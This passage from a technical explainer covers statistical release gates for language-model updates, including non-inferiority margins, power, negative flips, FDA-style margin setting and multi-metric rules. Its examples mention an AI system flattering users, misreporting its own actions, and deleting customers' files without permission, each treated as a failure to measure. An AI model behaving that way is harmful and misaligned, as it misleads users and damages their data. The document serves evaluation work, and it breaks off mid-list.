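To pass, C needs a measured difference of at least −m + 1.645 × SE. For 80% power, the true difference D has to be a further 0.842 standard errors above that threshold, because a bell curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.842 standard errors below its centre. So

D + m = (1.645 + 0.842) × SE.

Writing v for the variance of the difference on a single prompt, SE = √(v/n), and solving for the number of prompts gives

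n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × v / (D + m)².

The two versions disagree on 4.5% of prompts, so v is about 0.045. If C is truly as honest as the incumbent, D is 0 and the test needs about 2,800 prompts. If C is truly half a point worse, it is half as far from the margin, and the test needs four times as many, about 11,100. If C is truly half a point better, the test needs about 1,200.

This adapts Miller's formula for planning tests of whether two models differ at all, and it is easy to get a sign wrong in the adaptation. In an example with a margin of 0.1 on a five-point satisfaction scale, Nettiksimmons finds that a test with 90% power needs 2,103 customers per group if the two versions are equal, but only 1,737 if the new one is worse by 0.01. The second figure should be about 2,600, because a version that is slightly worse is closer to the margin and so harder to tell apart from an unacceptable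 one.

The disagreement rate is unknown before testing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compares many pairs of models and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that v is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the score. A score of 95% gives 0.0475, close to the figure for C. The rule is based only on tests of whether answers are correct, so a developer testing honesty should treat it as a first guess and measure disagreement in a pilot.

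Published tests of this kind often use fewer prompts than these figures require. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares compressed programming models with larger files of the same models on 542 tasks, with a margin of 3 points, or about 16 tasks. After correction for testing several sizes, the model with 3 billion parameters passed clearly. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion narrowly missed, because a model exactly 3 points worse would have a 5.1% chance of doing at least as well, just over the usual 5% limit. With a 1-point margin, 542 tasks would have been far too few.

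### Which lower bound to trust

C's lower bound of −1.28 relies on the bell-curve approximation. The alternatives make weaker assumptions and give lower bounds.

| Method | Lower bound for C (points) | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1.28 | The sample contains plenty of disagreements in both directions |
| Exact | −1.85 | Scores are pass or fail and disagreements are few |
| Hoeffding | −5.97 | Scores lie in a known range and little else is known |

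The normal method fails when disagreements are rare. If two versions give the same result on all 100 prompts in a test, the estimated standard error is zero, so the lower bound is also zero and the candidate passes at any margin. Yet if the candidate failed on 2.9% of the prompts that the incumbent handles, none of those failures would appear in a sample of 100 about 5% of the time.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true scores and measured how often such intervals missed them. With 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The paper recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, whereas *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* sets the limit at about 100.

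An exact method calculates probabilities directly from the binomial distribution, which describes counts of passes and failures, instead of approximating it with a bell curve. Applying one to paired results is harder because each prompt has three possible outcomes. A cautious approach is to bound two rates separately, each with 97.5% confidence. For C, the share of prompts on which only the incumbent is honest is at most 3.28%, and the share on which only C is honest is at least 1.43%, so the loss is at most 1.85 points. Bowyer and colleagues note that exact intervals for a single score tend to be wider than necessary, and combining two of them adds to the excess width.

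The test of compressed programming models used a compromise called a score test. It keeps the bell curve but estimates the standard error as if the loss equalled the margin, so the standard error can't fall to zero. For C, the score test and the normal method give almost the same answer, as they usually do when there are dozens of disagreements in each direction.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any scores within a known range, however they are distributed. The lower bound is

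D̂ − W × √( ln(1/α) / 2n ),

where α is the permitted error rate, here 0.05, and W is the width of the range. A difference between two pass-or-fail scores runs from −1 to +1, so W is 2, and with 2,000 prompts the method subtracts 5.5 points. It takes no account of the fact that the two versions agree on 95.5% of prompts. Even if they scored exactly the same, a test with a 1-point margin would need about 60,000 prompts.

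This explains why Zhang and colleagues' gate for handwritten digits rejected every update. With about 36 examples of each digit, Hoeffding's method subtracts 41 points. Given the 3-point margin, an update would have had to gain 38 points on every digit to pass, but the incumbent was already right about 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that bounds that use the variance would be a useful extension.

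The normal bound is reasonable for C, which has 90 disagreements. With only a few disagreements, the developer should use an exact method or a score test. Hoeffding's bound is best reserved for very large samples of graded scores with an unusual distribution.

### Repeated answers and related prompts

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may report its actions honestly on one attempt and not on the next. Settings meant to remove this randomness do not remove all of it. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged model a second time, 1.3% of its results changed between right and wrong, and up to 2.8% did when they switched software or hardware. Some of the 90 disagreements between C and the incumbent could have the same cause.

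The developer can reduce this noise by asking each version every prompt several times and averaging. With K answers per prompt from each version, the variance becomes

v = (variation between prompts) + (variation between answers) / K.

Suppose, for illustration, that variation between answers accounts for 0.030 of the total of 0.045. With five answers per prompt, v falls to 0.021, and the number of prompts needed to pass an equally honest C falls from 2,800 to about 1,300. The number of answers rises from 5,600 to about 13,000, so using five answers per prompt makes sense when prompts are expensive to write and answers are cheap to generate and check.

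*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that, in a paired comparison, variation between answers to the same question usually exceeds variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a separate-sample test could detect a difference between two typical models only if it was at least 11 points. Pairing reduced this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging several answers per question reduced it to between 2 and 4 points.

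Counting five answers to one prompt as five independent prompts makes the standard error too small. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. In one of his examples, it also triples the variation between questions.

Prompts can also be related. If the 2,000 prompts consist of five questions about each of 400 spreadsheets, a version that misreads one spreadsheet may misreport its actions on all five, so the independent unit is the spreadsheet. Miller's formula sums the differences within each group before computing the standard error. For paraphrases of the same question, Kaplan similarly resamples whole questions. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) extends the non-inferiority test for grouped data to measures that are not simple averages.

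If the differences within a spreadsheet had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large. C's lower bound would fall from −1.28 to −1.55, and the test would need 5,000 prompts instead of 2,800. Even the corrected formula is unreliable with few groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were still too narrow in small samples.

Underestimating the standard error undermines the main advantage of the non-inferiority test. Kaplan cites Messing, who found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the paired standard error were off by that much, a candidate exactly at the margin would pass 16% to 26% of the time instead of 5%.

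### When the test refuses a good update

This test can block a good update merely because the developer has too little data, as C shows. The table gives the probability that each rule releases a candidate after a test on 2,000 prompts, assuming a 1-point margin and the same disagreement rate as C.

| True difference (points) | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
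| 0 | 98% | over 99.9% | 68% |
| −0.5 | 85% | 99.6% | 28% |
| −1 | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| −2 | 2% | 32% | 0.01% |

The non-inferiority test has about a 32% chance of rejecting a candidate that is exactly as honest as the incumbent, and a 72% chance of rejecting one that is half a point worse, even though the margin permits that difference.

Switching to the no-detected-harm rule would reduce wrongful refusals but increase wrongful releases. That rule releases a candidate that is worse by twice the margin about 32% of the time, the same rate at which the non-inferiority test refuses a candidate equal to the current model. The point-estimate rule usually gets the clear cases right with this much data, but it passes half of all candidates at the margin however many prompts the developer uses. With a small sample, it also passes many that are much worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a developer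 whose test lacks power should improve the evidence rather than change the direction of the test.

Using more prompts is the simplest improvement, but the developer can't add some after C fails and run the test again, because each extra attempt gives an unacceptable candidate another chance to pass by luck. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) offers a method that allows continual checking. It treats the test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis, starting with a stake of 1. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large profit is strong evidence against the hypothesis. With a 5% error rate, the method rejects a hypothesis once the stake reaches 40, and the chance of a wrong decision stays below 5% whenever the developer stops.

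The method also reduces the amount of human labelling. When both versions give the same final answer to a question, their scores on it are equal, so nobody has to check whether the answer is right. For the remaining questions, another language model predicts which version is correct, and people label a selection of them to correct that model's mistakes. On questions from MMLU-Pro, the method needed fewer labels than competing methods. The reduction would be smaller for honest reporting, because two versions rarely describe their work in the same words, so a person or a model has to judge even the cases where both are honest.

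Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions on which the result is unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong, which cut the test almost in half. The remaining questions still captured 86% and 89% of the changes in two compressed versions. This shortened test works well for spotting a faulty compression method. It is riskier for a margin test on a retrained model, because an update may break something the incumbent always did correctly, and dropping those questions would count the failures as ties.

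A wider margin would also let more candidates pass, including C, which would pass on the existing data with a 1.5-point margin. That margin is legitimate only if the developer can justify a 1.5-point loss in terms of its effect on users. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* fixed its 2-point margin before the comparisons began, and describes it as the smallest that its paired comparisons could show. Dataset size determines which margins can be tested, but the developer needs other grounds for deciding how much dishonesty is tolerable.

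If none of this is feasible, the developer keeps the incumbent. In the invented example, users would then miss C's four-point gain in task success, and if C is actually as honest as the incumbent, they would gain nothing in return. The refusal should not count as evidence against C. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses a non-inferiority test to decide whether an image or text classifier is accurate enough for a new set of users, and labels a failed test "inconclusive" rather than "unsuitable". C's result on 2,000 prompts should be labelled the same way. If C's true loss is half a point, it would probably pass a fresh test with about 11,100 prompts.

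## Choosing the protected behaviours and the margins

The example used an assumed margin of 1 point. C failed its non-inferiority test at that margin but would have passed at a wider one, so the choice of margin can decide whether a model is released. The choice of which behaviours to test can also decide this, because the gate protects only the behaviours on its list.

### Drawing up the list

A developer that publishes a behaviour specification already has a first draft of its list of protected behaviours. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such specification, which is meant to include every high-level policy relevant to evaluation. The specification separates hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults such as truthfulness and tone, which apply until someone asks for something else. OpenAI has also released test scenarios that cover as much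 of the specification as possible with a small number of examples.

A specification describes intended behaviour, however, which can differ from the incumbent's actual behaviour that a gate protects. OpenAI usually writes its specification up to three months ahead of its current models and acknowledges that those models do not yet fully comply. Some entries therefore describe behaviour that an update cannot lose because the incumbent never had it. The specification also omits some behaviours because nobody at the company intended them, even though customers may rely on them.

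Developers can also add behaviours to the list based on past incidents. After OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, flattery became an obvious behaviour to measure before every release.

Customers' dependencies are harder for a developer to see. A business may have spent weeks adjusting a prompt to suit one model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that, on the same documents, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. Two customers using these prompts for the same job would have reported opposite results. A developer could ask both to contribute test cases that use their own prompts.

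Laws and contracts also create duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, generally requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Such a duty does not depend on how well the incumbent performed, so the criterion should be a fixed minimum instead of a permitted loss relative to the incumbent.

### Average, slice or single case

A developer can protect honesty on average, within each slice, or on particular prompts. In the test of C on 2,000 prompts, the incumbent alone was honest on 50 and C alone was honest on 40. Suppose that 200 of the prompts involved spreadsheets, and that these included 30 of the 50 losses and none of the gains. C's average honesty would still be half a percentage point lower than the incumbent's, but its honesty about spreadsheets would be 15 points lower.

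A separate limit for spreadsheets would catch this if the developer had defined that slice in advance. Zhang and colleagues note that their guarantee does not cover undiscovered slices or individual answers.

Protecting individual answers means counting negative flips, the cases that the incumbent handled correctly and the candidate gets wrong. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, use a measure that Yan and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2021:

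negative flip rate = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases).

In one study, researchers gave each language model a small add-on trained for one task, then replaced the model with its successor and retrained the add-on in the same way. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sentence that best continues a passage, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy from 72.74% to 72.91%, yet 10.27% of all cases were negative flips. Llama 2 failed about one in seven of the questions that Llama 1 had answered correctly, and correctly answered a similar number that Llama 1 had failed.

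The choice of denominator can change the rate a lot. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases that the old version got right, which always gives a higher rate than dividing by all cases. When Echterhoff and colleagues updated Microsoft's Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, negative flips made up only 2.01% of all the GSM8K maths problems. But Phi 1 had solved only 3.41% of the problems, so the update lost about 59% of Phi 1's correct answers.

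Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) found the same pattern in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four other tasks. After training, 3.56% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% changed from wrong to right, so average accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. These figures average only two training runs, but the losses are far larger than the change in average accuracy.

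Almost any change would cause some flips. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, measured this for search tools, which find passages for a language model to read. They replaced BM25, an older keyword-matching method, with three newer ones. On a set of questions about Wikipedia, with ten passages per question, the replacements lost between 63 and 97 of BM25's 1,600 successes, although each gained more than 1,100 others. Slightly changing BM25's settings lost 20 or 23 of the 1,600.

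The number of flips also depends on how success is defined. On questions that need several passages, one replacement lost 2.2% of BM25's successes when success meant finding one relevant passage, and 13.7% when it meant finding all of them. A developer therefore has to define "handled correctly" before setting a limit on flips.

Developers can train a model to produce fewer negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues trained the new add-on further, steering it towards the new model wherever it already predicted the right next word and towards the old model elsewhere. For Llama 2 on HellaSwag, this reduced negative flips from 10.27% to 6.10% and raised accuracy to 79.53%, perhaps because the add-on combined what both models had learned. The training helped little where the new model was already much better than the old one. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, negative flips on HellaSwag rose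 slightly, from 3.09% to 3.33%.

Protecting old successes can also reduce the number of new ones. When Irankhah and Arif combined one of the new search tools with BM25, lost questions fell from 97 to 23, but the net gain also fell, from 1,177 to 873. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a similar risk for image classifiers, which may learn new categories less well if training protects the old ones.

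A limit on negative flips can serve as a constraint. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues formulated model updates this way, capping the flip rate at zero or a small constant. A release gate can't require zero flips on a large test, because even an unchanged model answers some prompts differently when rerun. A zero cap suits a short list of critical cases, such as the prompts behind a past incident, and the developer should run each case several times.

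Echterhoff and colleagues would also count changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around a model's mistakes. Suppose the office assistant always writes dates in the wrong order and a customer's software corrects them. An update that fixes the dates would break the customer's records. But a developer that protected every such mistake could never fix them, so it might be better to announce the change and give customers time to adapt.

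### How drug regulators set a margin

Researchers test some new drugs against an established drug because giving patients a placebo would deny them a treatment that prevents death or serious harm. Without a placebo group, the trial cannot show directly that either drug works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to handle this in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), using two quantities:

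- M1 is the entire effect of the established drug compared with a placebo, which researchers estimate from earlier trials.
- M2 is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable.

The margin is normally M2. M2 can never exceed M1, because a new drug that lost all of M1 would be no better than a placebo.

The FDA illustrates the method with streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials suggested that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. To be cautious, the FDA used the lower bound as M1. It then required a new drug to keep at least half of this benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. A trial of reteplase ruled out an increase that large in the death rate, and the FDA approved the drug.

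This reasoning assumes that the established drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the earlier ones, which is called the constancy assumption. It also assumes that the trial has assay sensitivity, meaning that it could have detected a difference between the drugs if there had been one. For example, if patients in both groups skip their pills, the two drugs will look alike whatever their true effects.

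Setting M2 remains a matter of judgement. The FDA accepts a wider margin when a new drug has fewer side effects and expects a narrower one when treatment failure is irreversible. Drug companies complained that the draft guidance defined M2 vaguely and subjectively. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version did not redefine it.

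### Applying the method to honesty

Suppose that honest reporting rose from 85% in the previous generation to 95% in the incumbent, and that the developer wants to keep at least 80% of this invented gain. M1 is then 10 points, and the margin is

(1 − 0.80) × (95 − 85) = 2 points.

C's lower bound was −1.28 points, so C passes. The FDA's more cautious method would base the margin on the lower bound of the gain. If testers had tested the two generations on separate samples of 2,000 prompts, that bound would be about 8.2 points and the margin about 1.6, and C would still pass. The developer must choose the method before seeing C's results, or it could pick whichever one lets C through.

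Nettiksimmons applies the same upper limit to software. The margin for replacing a feature must be smaller than the improvement the feature made when it was introduced. Otherwise, the replacement could pass even if it were no better than having no feature.

The analogy with drugs is weak in several places. One is that the previous generation of a model is not a natural zero in the way a placebo is. If an early model reported its actions honestly only 55% of the time, measuring the gain from that model would give an M1 of 40 points and a margin of 8. If honesty did not improve in the last generation, measuring from the previous model would give an M1 of zero and allow no loss. The margin therefore depends on which baseline the developer chooses.

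The FDA also uses M1 for a different purpose, which is to establish that a new drug works at all, and its guidance explicitly gives no recommendations for using these trials to evaluate safety. Keeping 80% of a gain may be reasonable for task success, but it is harder to defend for harmful requests, because the people harmed by the loss get nothing in return.

When the FDA approves a new drug, the old one remains available, so doctors can still prescribe it to patients who do better on it. A model update often replaces the old model for everyone, which is a reason to allow smaller losses than the FDA does.

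The developer has an advantage over a drug researcher because it can run the previous generation again, on the same prompts as the incumbent and the candidate, and measure M1 directly instead of assuming that an old estimate still holds. It should score all three versions with the same grader, because the document-grading study shows that a newer model can grade very differently from an older one under the same instructions.

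Running the previous generation again also checks assay sensitivity. Suppose a faulty grader gives random verdicts half the time. Every measured difference between versions then shrinks by half, so a true loss of 3 points appears as 1.5 and may pass a 2-point margin. More prompts would only measure the shrunken difference more precisely. But the known 10-point gap between the generations would also appear as 5, so the developer could tell that the test had lost half its sensitivity.

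### Points, ratios and floors

A margin in percentage points allows a larger relative increase in failures when the existing failure rate is lower. If honesty is at 95%, a 2-point margin lets the failure rate rise from 5% to 7%. If honesty is at 99.5%, the same margin lets it rise from 0.5% to 2.5%, which means five times as many false reports.

The developer can instead limit the ratio of the two failure rates. A maximum ratio of 1.4 allows a 5% failure rate to rise to 7%, but a 0.5% rate to rise only to 0.7%. The FDA switched to ratios for later clot-dissolving drugs because death rates were falling as general care improved, and the relative benefit seemed more stable than the absolute benefit.

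Ratio limits require more data when failures are rare. Detecting an increase from 5% to 7% with 80% power takes roughly 700 prompts, while detecting one from 0.5% to 0.7% takes about 7,700, using the rule of thumb that the variance is about p(1 − p). Ratio limits can also be too lenient when failures are common, since a limit of 1.4 would allow an increase from 30% to 42%. A developer could require a candidate to meet both kinds of limit.

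Both kinds compare the candidate with the incumbent, so both allow the incumbent's faults to persist. In the office example, the incumbent complies with 20 of every 1,000 harmful requests. With a 1-percentage-point margin, a candidate that complies with nearly 30 could still be accepted, and the rule would never require the number to fall below 20.

A floor is a fixed minimum that applies whatever the incumbent does. It also stops small permitted losses from adding up indefinitely over successive updates. On its own, though, a floor allows a large loss in a single step. With a floor of 90% for honesty, B's score of 90.0% would be just high enough, even though B makes twice as many false reports as the incumbent. Combining the two gives

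lowest acceptable honesty = the higher of (incumbent − margin) and the floor,

which here is the higher of 93% and 90%.

A floor causes a problem when the incumbent is already below it. Suppose the developer decides that an assistant must decline at least 99% of harmful requests. All four versions in the example fail, including D, which is the safest at 98.5%. Rejecting D would keep a more harmful model in service. The rule therefore needs a provision for this case, such as releasing a candidate shown by the data to be safer than the incumbent, or withdrawing the feature until some version reaches the floor.

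### Margins that depend on the size of the test

Developers may be tempted to set the margin at whatever their test can detect. Suppose a developer always chooses a margin that gives a candidate as honest as the incumbent an 80% chance of passing. If this candidate's disagreement rate with the incumbent is the same as C's, the margin would depend on the number of prompts as follows.

| Prompts | Resulting margin (points) |
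|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 |
| 500 | 2.4 |
| 2,000 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 |

With 100 prompts, even B's five-point drop in honesty would count as "not worse". A smaller test would widen the margin without changing the chance of passing, so the developer would have no reason to collect more data.

Drug regulators sometimes accept wider margins for practical reasons. The FDA says that large heart trials rarely require a new drug to keep more than half of the old one's effect, even where a stricter requirement might be clinically reasonable, because the trials would become too large to run. AI developers can often write or generate more prompts, which is easier than recruiting thousands of heart patients. A developer that still cannot test the margin it needs should say so instead of widening the margin.

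### Harms too rare to compare

Comparing the two versions may reveal almost nothing about rare and severe harms, such as an assistant deleting a customer's files without permission. Both versions will probably show no cases, and one could still be many times more dangerous than the other. A limit on the candidate's own rate of these harms is more useful.

Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no such event. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper bound after n trials without an event is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

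A rate of 0.1% may be far too high. If users gave the assistant a million comparable tasks a day, that rate would mean about 1,000 deletions daily. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 trials without a deletion. A single deletion in 3,000 trials would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

Requiring zero events will also block some good candidates. A version with a true rate of one in 10,000 would show at least one event in 3,000 trials about 26% of the time. The trials must also be independent, so running 100 prompts 30 times each does not give 3,000 independent trials. If testers write prompts designed to provoke the harm, the result bounds the rate only for such prompts, and the rate in ordinary use may be very different.

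### Who decides what to protect

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. GPT-5 scored higher on standard benchmarks, but many users complained that it was colder, and some said they had lost a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back. He acknowledged that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

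The complaints show that some people valued traits the benchmarks didn't cover. They don't show how many users preferred GPT-4o, since those who liked GPT-5 had less reason to speak up. A blind comparison by regular GPT-4o users, with questions about tone as well as accuracy, might have revealed before the release that these traits mattered to some of them.

Adding "warmth" to the list would not have been simple, however. Only a few months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the same model because it flattered people. In a non-inferiority test, more of a trait always counts as better, so the test would not stop warmth from turning into flattery. An equivalence test, which Nettiksimmons also describes, fits better because it requires the whole confidence interval to lie between a lower and an upper limit, though someone still has to decide how much warmth is too much.

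OpenAI says that any employee can propose changes to its behaviour specification, that staff from several departments approve the final text, and that public feedback has led to many revisions. The company argues that a written specification helps people tell a bug from an intended feature. But people outside the company can only comment, and a user who depends on an unintended behaviour may not realise this until an update removes it.

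Users know best what they rely on, which is a good reason to let them nominate protected behaviours. They are less able to judge harm to others, or to notice when a model is flattering them. For matters of taste, the developer can avoid some disputes by keeping the old version available, as OpenAI did for subscribers. That does not work for safety, because an unsafe model often harms people other than those who choose to keep using it.

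## Combining many requirements and many candidates in one decision

A developer with a list of protected behaviours, each with its own margin, must combine many test results into one decision. Suppose the office assistant has ten requirements and the developer tests each at the 5% level. Whether the developer should make each test stricter to compensate for the ten chances of error depends on whether the candidate has to pass all ten tests or only one.

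### Passing every test

In an intersection-union test, the developer releases a candidate only if it passes every test. Each is the non-inferiority test for a single measure, run at the full 5% level. Zhang and colleagues give a short proof that false releases stay within 5%:

1. Suppose the candidate is in truth worse than some margin allows. Pick one measure on which this is so, for example honesty about spreadsheets.
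2. To reach users, the candidate has to pass all the tests, including the one for spreadsheets.
3. A candidate with a true loss at or beyond the margin passes that test at most 5% of the time, so it cannot pass all of them more often than that.

In symbols, with s* for the measure picked in step 1,

P(passes every test) ≤ P(passes test s*) ≤ 0.05.

The proof holds for any number of tests, whether or not they are independent. Extra tests only give a harmful candidate more ways to fail, so the true rate of false release is often far below 5%. For example, a candidate exactly at the margin on two independent measures would pass both tests 0.25% of the time. The rate comes close to 5% only when a candidate has a loss near the margin on one measure and easily passes the tests on all the others.

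If success on any one of several measures is enough, each extra measure gives a useless drug another chance to look effective. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of a burn drug that would be worth approving if it either closed wounds faster or reduced scarring. With ten independent measures, a useless drug would succeed on at least one about 22% of the time if each were tested at 2.5%, and about 40% of the time at 5%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. The FDA also describes migraine drug trials that must show an improvement in both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. These trials need no correction because only one combination of results counts as success.

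*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) counts a new training method as non-inferior only if its lower confidence bound clears the margin on both of two image-generation benchmarks, without correcting for multiple comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that gained 8 points on 31 of 32 slices and lost 2.2 points on the last, where the margin was 2 points. They ran 20,000 trials with 512 test examples per slice. The candidate passed the intersection-union test in 2.6% of trials and a no-detected-harm rule in 99.7%.

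The second figure is so high partly because the no-detected-harm rule included a Bonferroni correction. Testing each of 32 slices for harm at the 5% level would raise many false alarms, so Zhang and colleagues divided the 5% by 32. That makes every alarm harder to trigger, including the one that should have gone off. The rule's release rate was 93% with one slice and already 99% with eight. The correction protects against false claims of benefit, but it makes false release more likely when a developer applies it to tests for harm.

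*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release gate for applications built on language models. The gate promotes a new build if all five quality scores reach their thresholds, rejects it if any score falls far below, and holds it for engineers to examine if a score narrowly misses. It compares the measured scores directly with the thresholds, as a point-estimate rule does, so it does not account for sampling error.

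### The price in power

Requiring a candidate to pass every test makes good candidates more likely to be rejected. If ten tests are independent and each has 80% power, an acceptable candidate passes all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. For 80% power overall, each test needs a power of 0.8^(1/10), or about 97.8%.

The table shows the burden this adds for measures like honest reporting, assuming a 1-point margin, a 4.5% disagreement rate and a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent.

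| Independent requirements | Joint power if each test has 80% | Power each test needs for 80% overall | Prompts per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 2,800 |
| 2 | 64% | 89.4% | 3,800 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 97.8% | 6,000 |
| 32 | 0.08% | 99.3% | 7,600 |

The number of prompts per requirement grows slowly, but the total grows faster. Testing ten behaviours that each need their own prompts would take about 60,000 prompts.

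In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the candidate truly gained 1 point on every slice and the margin was again 2 points. With 512 examples per slice, it passed the intersection-union test in 96% of trials with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. Dividing the 5% significance level by 32, which the proof shows is unnecessary, reduced the pass rate for 32 slices to zero. With 2,048 examples per slice, the candidate passed in every trial, even with 32 slices.

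The loss of power is smaller when results on different slices tend to rise and fall together, because a candidate that is lucky on one slice is likely to be lucky on the others. When Zhang and colleagues made all the sampling luck common to the 32 slices, the release rate with 512 examples rose from 24% to 96%. A developer can't count on results moving together, since honesty about spreadsheets and refusal of harmful requests may have little in common.

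Low joint power also makes a pass weaker evidence that a model is acceptable. The 5% limit caps the chance that a harmful candidate passes, but the share of released models that are harmful can be higher. Suppose half of all proposed updates are harmful, each with one loss exactly at the margin and large gains elsewhere, so that 5% of this half pass. If 10.7% of the acceptable half pass, nearly a third of released models will be harmful, compared with about 6% if 80% of the acceptable half pass.

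For drugs, the FDA rejects relaxing the significance level of each test, for example from 5% to 7%, to make up for the difficulty of passing them all. Doing so would weaken the evidence on each aspect of the disease that matters. The FDA also advises sponsors to think carefully before requiring success on more than two measures. That advice is harder to follow for a developer with ten protected behaviours, because a behaviour dropped from the list has no protection. The developer can merge closely related behaviours into one measure, but a gain on one could then hide a loss on another.

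### Spotify's rule, step by step

Spotify combines both kinds of requirement in one rule, which Schultzberg and colleagues set out for its online experiments. In their example of music and podcast listening, the team sorts its metrics into four types:

- *Success metrics* should improve. Here the metric is minutes of music played.
- *Guardrail metrics*, here podcast minutes, may not fall by more than a margin.
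- *Deterioration metrics* trigger an alarm if they get significantly worse. They include every success and guardrail metric, plus others such as the share of users whose app crashes.
- *Quality metrics* check the experiment itself, for example whether the split of users between the two versions matches the plan.

Spotify's rule is to ship the change if and only if

1. at least one success metric is significantly better,
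2. every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test,
3. no success, guardrail or deterioration metric is significantly worse, and
4. no quality test finds a problem.

Let S, G and Q be the numbers of success, guardrail and quality metrics, and let D be the number of deterioration metrics beyond the success and guardrail ones. Let α be the permitted rate of false release, and let α₋ be the total permitted rate of false alarms.

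| Type of metric | Test | Error level for each test |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Superiority | α / S |
| Guardrail | Non-inferiority | α |
| Deterioration | Significant loss | α₋ / (S + G + D + Q) |
| Quality | Depends on the check | α₋ / (S + G + D + Q) |

The team divides α among the success metrics because one success is enough, and leaves it whole for the guardrails because all of them have to pass. The alarms can only block a change, so they never increase false releases. They do sometimes block good changes by mistake, which is why the rule limits their total error and demands more power from the other tests. If β is the permitted chance of refusing a good change, each success and guardrail test may miss a good result with probability at most

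β* = (β − α₋) / ((1 − α₋)(G + 1)).

(The published proposition has α here, but its proof gives α₋. The result is the same when both are 5%.) The divisor is G + 1 because the success metrics together count as one more requirement.

For the office assistant, the rule might use one success metric (task success), three guardrails (honest reporting, declining harmful requests, and cost) and one quality check. With α and α₋ at 5% and β at 20%, each alarm test uses a 1% significance level and β* is about 3.9%, so the superiority and non-inferiority tests each need about 96% power.

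Schultzberg and colleagues tested their design in a simulation with five success metrics, five guardrails, two further deterioration metrics and two quality checks, all independent. When a change truly improved all the success metrics and harmed none of the guardrails, it shipped 26% of the time under a rule with no corrections, 32% when α was divided among all ten success and guardrail tests, as is common, and 86% under their design. A change with no effect shipped 4.2% of the time under their design, within the 5% target. Under the uncorrected rule, such a change shipped 11% of the time when the guardrails were instead strongly correlated and so tended to pass together.

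The alarm tests are no-detected-harm rules, so they can miss real harm. Schultzberg and colleagues concede this but keep the tests because they don't require teams without statistical training to choose a margin, which is difficult. This weakness matters most for success metrics, which have no non-inferiority test in this rule. If a developer listed both task success and safety as success metrics, a model could be accepted for a clear gain in task success despite an undetected loss in safety. Safety and protected behaviours should therefore be guardrail metrics.

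The alarms can also override the margins. The compressed Llama model, which had a significant loss of 0.61 points, would pass a guardrail with a 1-point margin, but the alarm would block it. Schultzberg and colleagues value this as protection against unnecessarily wide margins. It is a drawback for a developer that has justified its margin, because with enough data the alarm would detect any true loss, however small, including losses the margin was meant to allow.

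They also report that teams hesitate to name a metric as a guardrail when testing it would take too many users, and that people often use information from outside the experiment in the final decision. If a team still informally considers a metric it left out of the rule, the rule's error rates no longer apply to the team's actual decision.

### From a ranking to a sequence of tests

A lexicographic order can become a testing procedure in which each rank is a step. For the office assistant the steps might be:

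1. Safety: the candidate declines harmful requests no less often than the incumbent, within the margin.
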